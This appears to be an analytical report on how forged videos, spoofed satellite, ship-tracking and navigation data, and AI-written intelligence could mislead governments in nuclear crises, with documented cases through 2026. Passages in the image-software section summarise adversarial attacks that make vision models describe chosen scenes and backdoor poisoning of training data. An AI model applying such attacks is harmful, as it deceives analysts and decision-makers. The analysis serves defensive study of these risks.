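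The story was crude. The Irish Times' *Fake news story prompts Pakistan to issue nuclear threat* reported that it had errors in the headline and appeared alongside an article about Hillary Clinton staging a military coup. It also quoted the wrong man, Moshe Yaalon, who had left office in May. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that the first paragraph contradicted the headline by calling him a former minister.

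Israel's defence ministry replied the day after Asif's tweet that the report was entirely false. In The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*, a senior Pakistani foreign ministry official complained that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone, and that social media lets people react without thinking. Asif later deleted the tweet, according to NTI, which worried that the same mistake could happen during a diplomatic crisis.

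Asif could have checked with Pakistan's diplomats or intelligence services but apparently did not. Officials with access to good information therefore do not always use it. But a tweet commits nobody to action, and ministers probably take more care over orders to their armed forces. Israeli officials could also see at once what had gone wrong, because they knew their government had never made the threat Asif was answering. If a forgery had led him to move missiles without explanation, they would not have known why he was doing it.

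### False messages on hacked channels

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, hackers broke into the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), they changed the news ticker to show messages, supposedly from President Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons. A deepfake video of Zelensky with a similar message appeared the same day. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted the file two hours after it was created, and accounts on the Russian social network VK spread it further. Zelensky quickly filmed a reply calling the messages a childish provocation.

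The forgery was poor, with President Zelensky's head stuck on a pale, motionless body. According to the fact-checking site Mimikama, the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communications had already warned people on 2 March that a fake Zelensky might appear on television and announce a surrender. The security researcher John Scott-Railton said the video failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply fast (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022, *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake*).

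Forgeries may no longer be so poor. Hetzner and Kahn thought in 2022 that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reported that the tools were widely available by August 2026, and that forged videos of two lawmakers had drawn about 130,000 views in two weeks. A fast reply still works, but only if the leader can reach an audience. The Ukrainian warning of 2 March also said that Russia needed a fake victory and then a shutdown of the internet and outside contacts.

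The false Putin address of 5 June 2023 was more alarming. Hackers broadcast it on television and radio in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, Russian cities near the Ukrainian border, according to Semafor. In the version that Kyiv Post quotes, Putin appeared to say that Ukrainian troops "armed to the teeth by NATO" had invaded three Russian regions with Washington's support. He also appeared to declare martial law there and spoke of a general mobilisation. The Kremlin issued a denial hours after the broadcast, RFE/RL reported. The Belgorod authorities told residents that the message was a deepfake meant to cause panic. BNN Bloomberg found no indication of who was behind it.

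The address was plausible because the border was unsettled. TASS's *Kremlin unaware of possibility of declaring martial law in border regions*, published the next day, reports that journalists asked the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov about the situation in Novaya Tavolzhanka, in the Belgorod region, and he replied that servicemen were restoring order. When asked whether martial law or mobilisation was under discussion, he said he was unaware of it. A foreign government that believed the broadcast would have expected a much larger war involving NATO. No government is known to have acted on the broadcast.

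Hackers used official channels again on 1 November 2026, this time on both sides of the war. Wilkins (2026), in *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System*, reports that they first broke into Ukraine's Air Alert app, which millions of people use for warnings of attack. They announced a nuclear alert and said that an Oreshnik, a Russian ballistic missile, was on its way. Russia's emergencies ministry then said that its own app had come under a massive attack. Its users received messages telling them to take shelter because nuclear warheads were heading for every region of Russia. Nobody has identified the hackers, though Wilkins suspects someone outside the war, since both sides were targets.

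Plain text was enough for these warnings, because the apps made them credible. People would also normally look for a denial on the same channel that was hacked. Ukrainian officials dealt with the false alerts by shutting the app down, which also left people without its real warnings during a war.

### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

India launched its first strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. The conflict is the closest there has been to a real test of how forged statements affect a nuclear crisis. South Asian Voices describes deepfakes in which the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and his Pakistani counterpart, Shehbaz Sharif, each appeared to admit defeat. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM exposed another AI-made video, in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets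 (Global Voices, 2025).

Much of the false material needed no AI. According to EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, BBC journalists traced a clip of the supposed destruction of an Indian brigade headquarters, which had 600,000 views, to an older, unrelated video. Forged satellite images also circulated, according to the Taipei Times (2026). There were also reports that India had attacked the port of Karachi. The Indian navy later said that it had prepared a strike on the city but never carried it out. Those preparations would have made it hard for a Pakistani officer who believed the reports to spot the error.

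The Indian government accused Pakistan's military spokesman of showing edited Indian television footage at an official briefing, according to News On AIR's *PIB Fact Check exposes Pakistan's false claims using doctored Indian news footage* (2025). India was a party to the fighting, so the accusation needs independent support. Official evidence could reduce the demand for fakes. Jency Jacob of BOOM told the Reuters Institute in *Truth is the casualty* that Indian authorities had immediately shown images of the strikes' impact at press conferences. This satisfied Indian audiences at first, but false content surged on the Indian side the next day.

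The most worrying claim about these four days comes from Mirza, who writes that after India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May, people widely shared fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, and that this spread panic across the region. Mirza does not name the commander or the platform, or quote anyone who heard the recording. Without a fact-check or a news report from the time, the recording remains unconfirmed and should not count as a case in which a deepfake brought two countries closer to nuclear war.

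The evidence for another nuclear forgery is much better. On 13 May, three days after the ceasefire, an X user posted a letter in which Pakistan's climate ministry supposedly confirmed a radiation leak at a nuclear facility. Soch Fact Check found that the division named in the letter did not exist and that the star in the state emblem had eight points instead of five. The letter also contained misspellings such as "Confindental", and the fact-checkers thought its mistakes were typical of AI-generated content. The post had more than 453,800 views. Radio Free (2025) reports that several verified accounts shared the letter and that the Indian website OpIndia ran a story about it while conceding that it "could well be fake".

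Rumours of a leak reached officials. On the day the letter appeared, a journalist at a State Department briefing asked whether Washington had sent a team to Pakistan because of the rumours, and the spokesman said he had nothing to announce. The International Atomic Energy Agency denied any leak on 15 May. Separately, Khawaja Asif, the minister who had threatened Israel in 2016, tried to calm fears that Pakistan would use its nuclear weapons. He said the National Command Authority, which controls the weapons, had no meeting scheduled.

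All this is good evidence that false content spread, but not that it changed any military decision. Showing that would require an official who admitted acting on a forgery, or a movement of forces that followed one and had no better explanation, and neither is publicly known. The two governments also agreed to a ceasefire while their citizens were sharing videos of victories that had not happened, which suggests that public pressure was weaker than Mirza fears. The forgeries may still have had smaller effects, such as on how long the fighting lasted, but only records from inside the two governments could settle that.

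Forgers also imitated Donald Trump, a possible peacemaker between India and Pakistan. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* examined a clip in which he seemed to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire and warn of escalation into nuclear conflict. The clip was altered footage of a 2020 news conference.

### The imitation of Marco Rubio's voice

Before the ceasefire, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken separately to Pakistan's army chief and the foreign ministers of India and Pakistan. About five weeks after the ceasefire, someone using AI to imitate Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The State Department thought the impostor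 was probably seeking information or access to accounts. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

The department sent its warning to all embassies and consulates on 3 July, more than two weeks after the messages. That is slow compared with the public forgeries:

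| Forgery | Known reach | Time to official denial or warning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Israeli threat, 2016 | Asif, and hundreds who retweeted his reply | 4 days after the story, 1 day after the tweet | Dawn; The Times of Israel |
| Zelensky surrender, 2022 | A television news ticker, Telegram and VK | Same day | DFRLab |
| Putin martial-law address, 2023 | Television and radio in three border cities | Hours | Semafor; RFE/RL |
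| Pakistani radiation letter, 2025 | Over 453,800 views of one post | 2 days | Soch Fact Check |
| Rubio messages, 2025 | Five people | Over 2 weeks | KSL |

The messages to the ministers had by far the smallest audience and went longest without an official warning. When a forged video of a president appears on television, the real president soon hears about it, and thousands of strangers look for mistakes. But only the recipient can decide to check a private voicemail. Foreign ministers also expect urgent calls from Washington during a nuclear crisis, so a better imitation sent in May might have been more successful than this one was in June.

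### Dismissing real messages as fake

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject something genuine. Researchers have used the term "liar's dividend" since 2018 for the advantage deepfakes give to people who want to pass off real evidence as fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a standard feature of modern conflict. It cites a 2021 warning by Sam Gregory, head of the human rights group WITNESS, that authoritarian governments could use the mere existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine phone footage of state violence. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* gives an example from peacetime politics, Trump's baseless claim that pictures of large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated.

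Forged videos could also do harm in a nuclear crisis by leading a government to honestly mistake a real video for a fake. Suppose that a forged order to attack is circulating and the general who supposedly gave it goes on television to deny it. If the other side has already seen several fake videos of him that week, it may ignore this one as well. His government would then lose its quickest way of calming the crisis and have to rely on slower signals, such as sending missile launchers back to base and waiting for the other side to see the move by satellite.

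In 2022, some Russian commenters, who were members of the public rather than officials, guessed that Zelensky had posted the surrender video himself in desperation and then changed his mind, so they took his denial as confirmation. The Ukrainian government had sensibly warned people in advance to disbelieve any video of Zelensky surrendering. But if he had later needed to order a real ceasefire at short notice, that warning might have led some of his troops to think the order was fake. The State Department took a similar risk in 2025 when it suggested that diplomats warn foreign partners about impostors, since a minister who has heard that warning may be slower to trust a real call from Rubio.

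It is hard to say how much deepfakes add to the problem. Enemies distrusted each other's denials long before AI. The documented examples involve footage of violence and the size of crowds, not messages between governments in a nuclear crisis. Private channels may be less exposed than public video, although Murphy (2026) questions in *Lost Signals* whether leaders can still trust their crisis hotlines.

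### Whether a deepfake could fool a leader

Past incidents mostly involved poor forgeries, so they cannot show how officials would respond to good ones, but experiments could help. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* describes one in which a company inserted deepfakes into realistic military scenarios and found that even experienced war planners were susceptible. The forgeries distorted the planners' view of the situation and influenced what they did, which is a reason to doubt that experience is enough protection. But little can be concluded about the risk of war without knowing how many planners took part, how large the effect was, and what kind of action it changed. The kind of action matters because recommending a strike in response to a fake video could do harm, whereas requesting another reconnaissance flight would not.

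Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the danger of leaders being deceived is already serious. She notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Because a president can order a nuclear launch alone, she argues, deceiving one for even a few minutes could be disastrous. In her examples, a deepfake gives a false explanation for a real event, and an American leader who watches it might mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on US allies.

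Lin worries more about overloaded analysts. In extracts published in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he says analysts must treat every plausible lead as potentially meaningful, so even the forgeries they reject take up their time. He works through three hypothetical crises, over Taiwan, between the United States and North Korea, and during a NATO exercise in Europe, according to Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 23rd 2026* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) had developed four such scenarios, including one with India and Pakistan. Scenarios like these can illustrate how a crisis might escalate, but they can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

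In October 2026, Lin returned to the subject with the psychologist Paul Slovic, warning in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) that current AI could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots and overwhelm them with information. In August, a US special operations leader also said that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

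Two facts weigh against these warnings: leaders have classified sources that ordinary viewers lack, and no known deepfake has caused a military strike. There is also little evidence for Lin's claim that synthetic content often has "more impact than traditional intelligence" on early assessments and crisis briefings. A fake video is very unlikely to lead to an American nuclear launch if the warning satellites and radars show nothing.

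Classified sources are less useful for judging what an opponent intends. A satellite can show that missile brigades have left their bases, but not what their commander told his staff, which a forged recording can seem to reveal. Dumbacher adds that policymakers may trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment. A forgery is more likely to lead to a smaller step, such as a higher alert or a conventional strike, than to a nuclear launch, for which leaders would demand more proof.

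No forgery is known to have caused a strike. That is reassuring about crude public forgeries of famous people, which make up most of the known cases. It is weaker evidence about convincing forgeries, which have been cheap to make for only a few years, and about private messages sent at the worst moment of a crisis. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues for institutional rather than digital protection against deepfakes. In 2016, for example, Asif could probably have identified the fake story by calling his own foreign ministry, without any detection software.

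## False data from satellites, radars and ship trackers

Forgers can also fake evidence of what a country's forces are doing, such as a satellite image or a ship's track. Analysts often use satellite images to check what people say, so a fake image can mislead them about the facts and make the check unreliable.

Data from satellites, radars and ship trackers can go wrong at three points. A working sensor can pick up a false signal. Someone can add or change data on its way to users or on a server. Software can also misclassify genuine data, for instance by labelling a lorry as a missile launcher. Sending false navigation signals takes only radio equipment, but AI makes it easier to create plausible fakes of data in transit or storage. The software that classifies images is now often an AI system itself, which gives an attacker a new target.

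### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all of those signals at once from a single antenna. Humphreys built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008, long before today's AI. AI may be more useful to the defender here. *QUASAR* (2026) describes a trained classifier that recognises the physical "fingerprint" of a radar satellite's transmitter, so a receiver can reject imitations. The classifier is meant to counter an opponent who fabricates radar images to hide a military deployment.

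The largest recent case came with the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Ships' screens in the Persian Gulf showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*, by the ship-tracking company Windward, counted more than 1,650 vessels with interference on 7 March. Humphreys was "quite certain" that Iran was behind the spoofing. A specialist interviewed by Lloyd's List also suspected Iran of trying to close the strait. He or she added that neighbouring countries had switched on their own defences against drones and that the interference came from many sources.

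The false signals gave receivers wrong positions, but experienced crews were harder to fool. A captain whose ship appears to be crossing an airport knows that something is wrong and can steer by radar and by eye. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes a less obvious pattern off the United Arab Emirates on 10 March, when ships seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts at the tracking service MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false because they contradicted the headings that the ships were reporting. Energy analysts at Kpler tightened their monitoring to filter out crossings of the strait that had never happened. Tracks leading to a contested strait are much easier to believe than tracks across an airport, and in a war they could look like the start of an operation.

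### False ships and aircraft

Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. AIS has no built-in way to verify what a ship reports (Fortune, *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem*, 2026). Many ships also stop transmitting in wartime, and false tracks are harder to spot when so many real ones are missing. On 21 April 2026, only 74 of the 296 vessels Windward identified off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas were transmitting.

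Ship-tracking data can show a vessel at sea when it is in port. In February 2021, public tracking data showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Data analyst Bjorn Bergman then found a pattern that distinguished the false Swedish tracks from real ones and searched a global database for it, as he describes in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. Nearly a hundred naval vessels, almost all from the United States and Europe, had matching tracks. For 15 of them, Bergman could compare the track with a satellite image taken at the same time, and the ship was missing from the image every time. One set of tracks put the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off the coast of Ireland when they were in port elsewhere.

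The ships had apparently not broadcast these positions. Someone had added invented data to the stream from receivers on shore. They may have used a simulator like the one that ran some virtual sailing races, whose positions had earlier leaked into the same data. Bergman could not say who had done it or exactly how. Nothing in the investigation suggests that AI was used.

Several of the false tracks would have been serious provocations if real. One showed the American destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Another showed HMS Defender, a British destroyer, sailing to the naval base at Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea in June 2021, while a live webcam showed it tied up in Odessa. A few days later the Defender did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path.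 The ship was broadcasting its true position, which showed that it went only about 1.8 nautical miles into those waters. Bergman points out that if it had not been broadcasting, a false track could have shown it much closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. The false data got into public tracking services, but there is no sign that it deceived the Russian navy.

Aircraft can also broadcast false identities. From August 2025, a large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights while transmitting the registration codes of other aircraft, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post. It usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo plane and once, briefly, as a British Typhoon fighter. The real cargo plane was once in the air at the same time. Diplomats and analysts said the disguise was unlikely to fool military radar fully but could waste an opponent's time in a conflict.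 In 2020, China accused the US Air Force of posing as civilian aircraft at least 100 times that year, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post.

Satellites have similar weaknesses, though the evidence for them comes from research rather than known attacks. *Silent Subversion* (2026) shows in a simulator that a malicious component aboard a satellite can produce false readings in exactly the format operators expect. Engineers at the European Space Agency's operations centre were concerned enough about corrupted data to help define a research competition on it, described in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) warns that commercial operators increasingly share ground stations and relays, which gives an intruder more places to get in.

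### Misleading the software that reads images

Satellites now collect more images than people can look at, so armed forces use software to pick out the ones that matter. Researchers have known for years that inputs designed to mislead such software can make it fail. In one experiment, an image classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle because of a special pattern on its shell.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examined how much such attacks would help an opponent of the US military. The researchers trained a simple classifier that labelled 73 per cent of its test images correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier could cut that to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could cut it to 18 per cent. But these were small everyday pictures that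 the researchers could alter directly. In the field, an opponent would usually have to change the appearance of a real object and hope that the change still fooled the classifier when seen from the air. An opponent who could alter the images inside a military network could do worse things there. The researchers concluded that attacks meant to hide objects were less of a danger than the academic literature implied.

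They did not study attacks that make software detect objects that aren't there, which may matter more in a crisis. But hiding objects can also cause alarm. If the software stops recognising the launchers at a missile base, its count will fall just as it would if the launchers had been driven away.

Newer systems describe an image in words instead of choosing from a list of labels. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to satellite images that led several of these models to describe a scene the researchers had chosen. The attack worked on general models and on ones built for satellite images, without access to their inner workings. A fluent description of the wrong scene is more dangerous than a random error because it can match what analysts already suspect. The attacker still has to get the altered image to the model, which would be hard with a military satellite's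 own feed and much easier with a picture that an analyst has downloaded from the internet.

An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes backdoor poisoning, in which the trained model works normally until a particular cue appears in the input, then gives the wrong answer. *AutoDetect* (2025), which deals with military object detection, notes that testers would notice cruder tampering that made a model always fail on one class of object. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the cue. Developers can reduce the danger by checking where their training data comes from and screening it for anomalies.

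### Forged satellite images in the 2026 war with Iran

Forging the picture itself is simpler than misleading the software. Early in the US-Iran war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered copy of it, with parked vehicles in exactly the same places supposedly a year later. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) reported that Google's detection tool had found the hidden watermark that the company's AI leaves in its images.

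Chopra reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the newspaper's post had more than 950,000 views and that the picture reached millions as it spread in several languages. The picture deceived social media users, while American commanders could check with the base. But Iran really had attacked that base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, so anyone who looked into the story would have found some truth in it.

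Other fakes imitated the work of experts. An account on X posing as the Chinese satellite-intelligence company MizarVision posted fake pictures of a burning refinery in Qatar, in which all the smoke plumes were at nearly the same stage. Another fake purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran, but the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. Specialists could easily find these mistakes, but most people have little idea what a satellite image should look like. Real images were also scarce because many commercial providers had restricted access to prevent their use in military targeting.

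On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated false scenes at any real location from a typed description. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that journalists easily made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Google withdrew the tool the next day. It stressed that the pictures carried a watermark and did not appear to other users in the main version of Google Earth, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). A watermark had helped to expose the Bahrain forgery, but only to people who checked for one.

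The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows how easily Google's tool could have produced fake satellite images of nuclear forces, with a picture of an invented Russian missile silo next to a real one. According to the article, such images are unlikely to start wars by themselves but will probably cause panic and confusion. That seems right for governments with their own reconnaissance satellites. Governments that depend on commercial images are easier to deceive, especially when companies have stopped releasing them.

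### Why missile-warning sensors are harder to deceive

There is no publicly known case of AI spoofing a nuclear early-warning system. Governments might have kept such an attack secret, but there are technical reasons to expect these attacks to be rare. The cases above involved open systems, which accept data from almost anyone, whereas a missile-warning network uses sensors that the military controls.

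| Source of data | Who can put data into it | What a convincing fake requires |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images on social media | Anyone | One edited picture |
| Public ship tracking | Ships, and people who share data from receivers on shore | A plausible track in the right format |
| Satellite navigation | Anyone with a transmitter in range | Radio signals that the receiver accepts |
| Missile warning | The military's own satellites and radars | Matching infrared and radar evidence, or a break-in to a closed network |

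The American instruction on missile warning that Hayes analysed shows some of the difficulty of deceiving the warning network. A single office controls changes to the network's design and procedures. For regional warning, staff rate satellite coverage as fully working only if two satellites can see the whole area from different angles. The main warning radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Each of these sensors is another that a forger would have to deceive. The ground stations that the regional and national systems share are a more worrying weakness, because the false data of 1979 and 1980 entered the American system at a point after the sensors, and a forger would probably aim there too.

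### False signs that an attack is coming

False data can influence a nuclear crisis without affecting any of this equipment. The same instruction defines strategic warning as notice, minutes to days or longer in advance, that an enemy may be about to start hostilities. Under the instruction, that notice is expected to come from intelligence sources. Those sources can include the images and tracking data that are easiest to falsify.

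Suppose that, in the hypothetical border war, an altered satellite image shows empty garrisons where the missile brigades should be. Analysts may conclude that the brigades are dispersing, which armies do either to protect launchers from attack or to prepare to fire them. A false picture of a burning air base could suggest that the war has already widened. Neither picture would register as a missile launch on any warning sensor, but either would give officers a reason to believe an ambiguous warning that arrived an hour later.

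In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he thinks AI is almost certain to be used in neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems, and he fears that leaders might not know how far it has shaped what they are told. He also expects opponents to use AI-written disinformation to manipulate the signs that analysts watch for.

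A government can often check a suspicious image by taking another, but only if a satellite is in the right place. Bergman relied on European satellites, one type of which passes over any point in Europe about every other day. When a false track showed the USS Roosevelt entering Russian waters, it was so short that no satellite image existed to compare it with. Military satellites may return sooner, but a deception that needs to last only an hour can still begin and end between passes.

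### When several sources are really one

People trust a report more when a second source agrees with it, which is reasonable only if the sources could not both be wrong for the same reason. In the Strait of Hormuz, one false navigation signal caused a ship's receiver to calculate the wrong position, which the ship's AIS transmitter then broadcast. Other ships and coastal stations picked up the broadcast, and tracking websites showed the position on their maps. An analyst who compared the ship's log, a coastal station and two websites would have found four records that agreed with each other and were all wrong. The invented warships of 2021 could spread in a similar way, because public tracking sites pass their data on to other providers.

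American missile-warning procedures guard against counting the same event twice. The network sends reports by two communication routes in case one fails, and the receiving computer deletes the second copy. Under the instruction that Hayes analysed, it is also an error for one warning unit to report a single missile under two track numbers. Newspapers and social media have no such filter, and a forged picture can look better supported each time somebody reposts it.

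AI models can also create false agreement between sources. If one model reads images from three satellites, a flaw in the model can affect all three readings. Using a different model for each satellite helps less than one might expect, because models often share weaknesses. Fu and colleagues designed their altered images against several image-reading systems at once so that the effect would carry over to models not used in the design.

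Combining different kinds of sensor is a better defence, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it, because a pattern that fools a camera will not necessarily fool a radar. But the protection depends on how the system combines them. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) examines Chinese research on using AI to merge readings from several sensors into a single verdict on whether a missile is coming. Merging reduces noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails, but it can also make it impossible to tell whether the satellites and radars each detected the missile or one strong false reading outweighed the rest. An officer who sees only "missile, high confidence" has lost the protection of dual phenomenology, which is independent confirmation from two kinds of sensor, even though both kinds are still running.

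China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require each to confirm an attack separately. Richter and Tom think it probably does not, partly because its military writings strongly emphasize reacting quickly. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, in which the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack. This evidence is indirect, since published research may reveal little about secret procedures, and Richter and Tom say they cannot be highly confident. They would be more reassured by signs that Chinese officers receive a separate assessment from each type of sensor and treat the combined assessment only as advice.

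## False intelligence reports written by AI

Commanders seldom look at raw satellite readings or ship tracks. They read reports in which analysts interpret such data, and AI now helps write some of these reports. The reports can be wrong even when nobody has forged the data and the sensors have worked properly. The best-known example is the false report of spring 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo.

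### The Chinese ship incident

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen first reported for CNN that AI had helped produce a false US intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. They cited four people familiar with the incident. An analyst in US Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's commando forces, had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

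The report circulated widely within the military, and commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military aircraft took off. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation was due to start. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation went no further.

By then the false signal had passed the early checks and forces were already moving. The only steps left were the boarding and China's response.

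Nobody has said publicly why the officials looked at the intelligence again. If every boarding plan includes a review of the underlying intelligence, that review caught the error late but would probably have caught it on any other day too. If one officer happened to notice something odd in the wording, the same report might have got through on a busier night.

The analyst who wrote the report may also have been far from the officers planning the boarding. Three senators who later wrote about the incident attributed the report to Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii, while a different command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. If the senators are right, the officers probably did not know the analyst and could not easily ask how he or she had identified the cargo.

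### How good the evidence is

All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and they do not all support every part of the story.

| What CNN reported | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the preparations to board |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

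Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a defence official as telling the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports, which neither confirms nor denies anything. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond.

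CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Mistaking farm machinery for nuclear components would be a much worse error than mistaking missile parts for them. The source who called the report "entirely false" suggests a gross error, but that is one person's description. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

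The main official reaction came from Congress, where Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate, and whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. Although the senators can see classified material, in the letter they relied on "a public report" of the aborted operation and described the cause as a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a false output that a model presents as fact. The letter therefore doesn't independently confirm the story, though it shows that they took it seriously.

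CNN's account is probably right in outline. The Pentagon did not deny it, although a denial would have been useful because President Xi Jinping was due in Washington six days after the story appeared. The details are less certain, especially how close the boarding party was to the ship.

### Whether the report "almost started a war"

The phrase conflates an armed boarding of a Chinese ship, which nearly happened, with a war that might have followed. CNN's reporters wrote more cautiously that any American operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The Straits Times' headline mentions only a boarding. At the other extreme, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction.

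Several more things would have had to go wrong for the two countries to go to war. The boarding would probably have had to turn violent, for instance because the crew resisted or a Chinese warship intervened. China's government would then have had to respond with force instead of a protest, and the United States would have had to use force in return.

Earlier incidents suggest that this was unlikely. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made components thought to be bound for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship continue. In a closer parallel, the United States claimed in 1993 that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship, which waited at sea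 for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology but did not get one. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, killing three Chinese journalists. Angry crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two countries did not fight.

These precedents are only partly reassuring, because China is far stronger now than it was in the 1990s. The United States was already fighting in the region in spring 2026, so a Chinese captain might have expected an approaching American force to attack. But both governments had reasons to contain a crisis that spring, and Hegseth shook hands with Xi in Beijing in May.

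The type of operation also mattered. A boarding party would have searched the ship and discovered that the nuclear components did not exist. This would have been humiliating, but it would have given American leaders a reason to stop. If the same report had led to a missile strike, the evidence might have sunk with the ship, and officials in Washington could have continued to believe the report. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) describes the incident as a near-attack on the ship, which hides the difference between boarding it and striking it with a missile.

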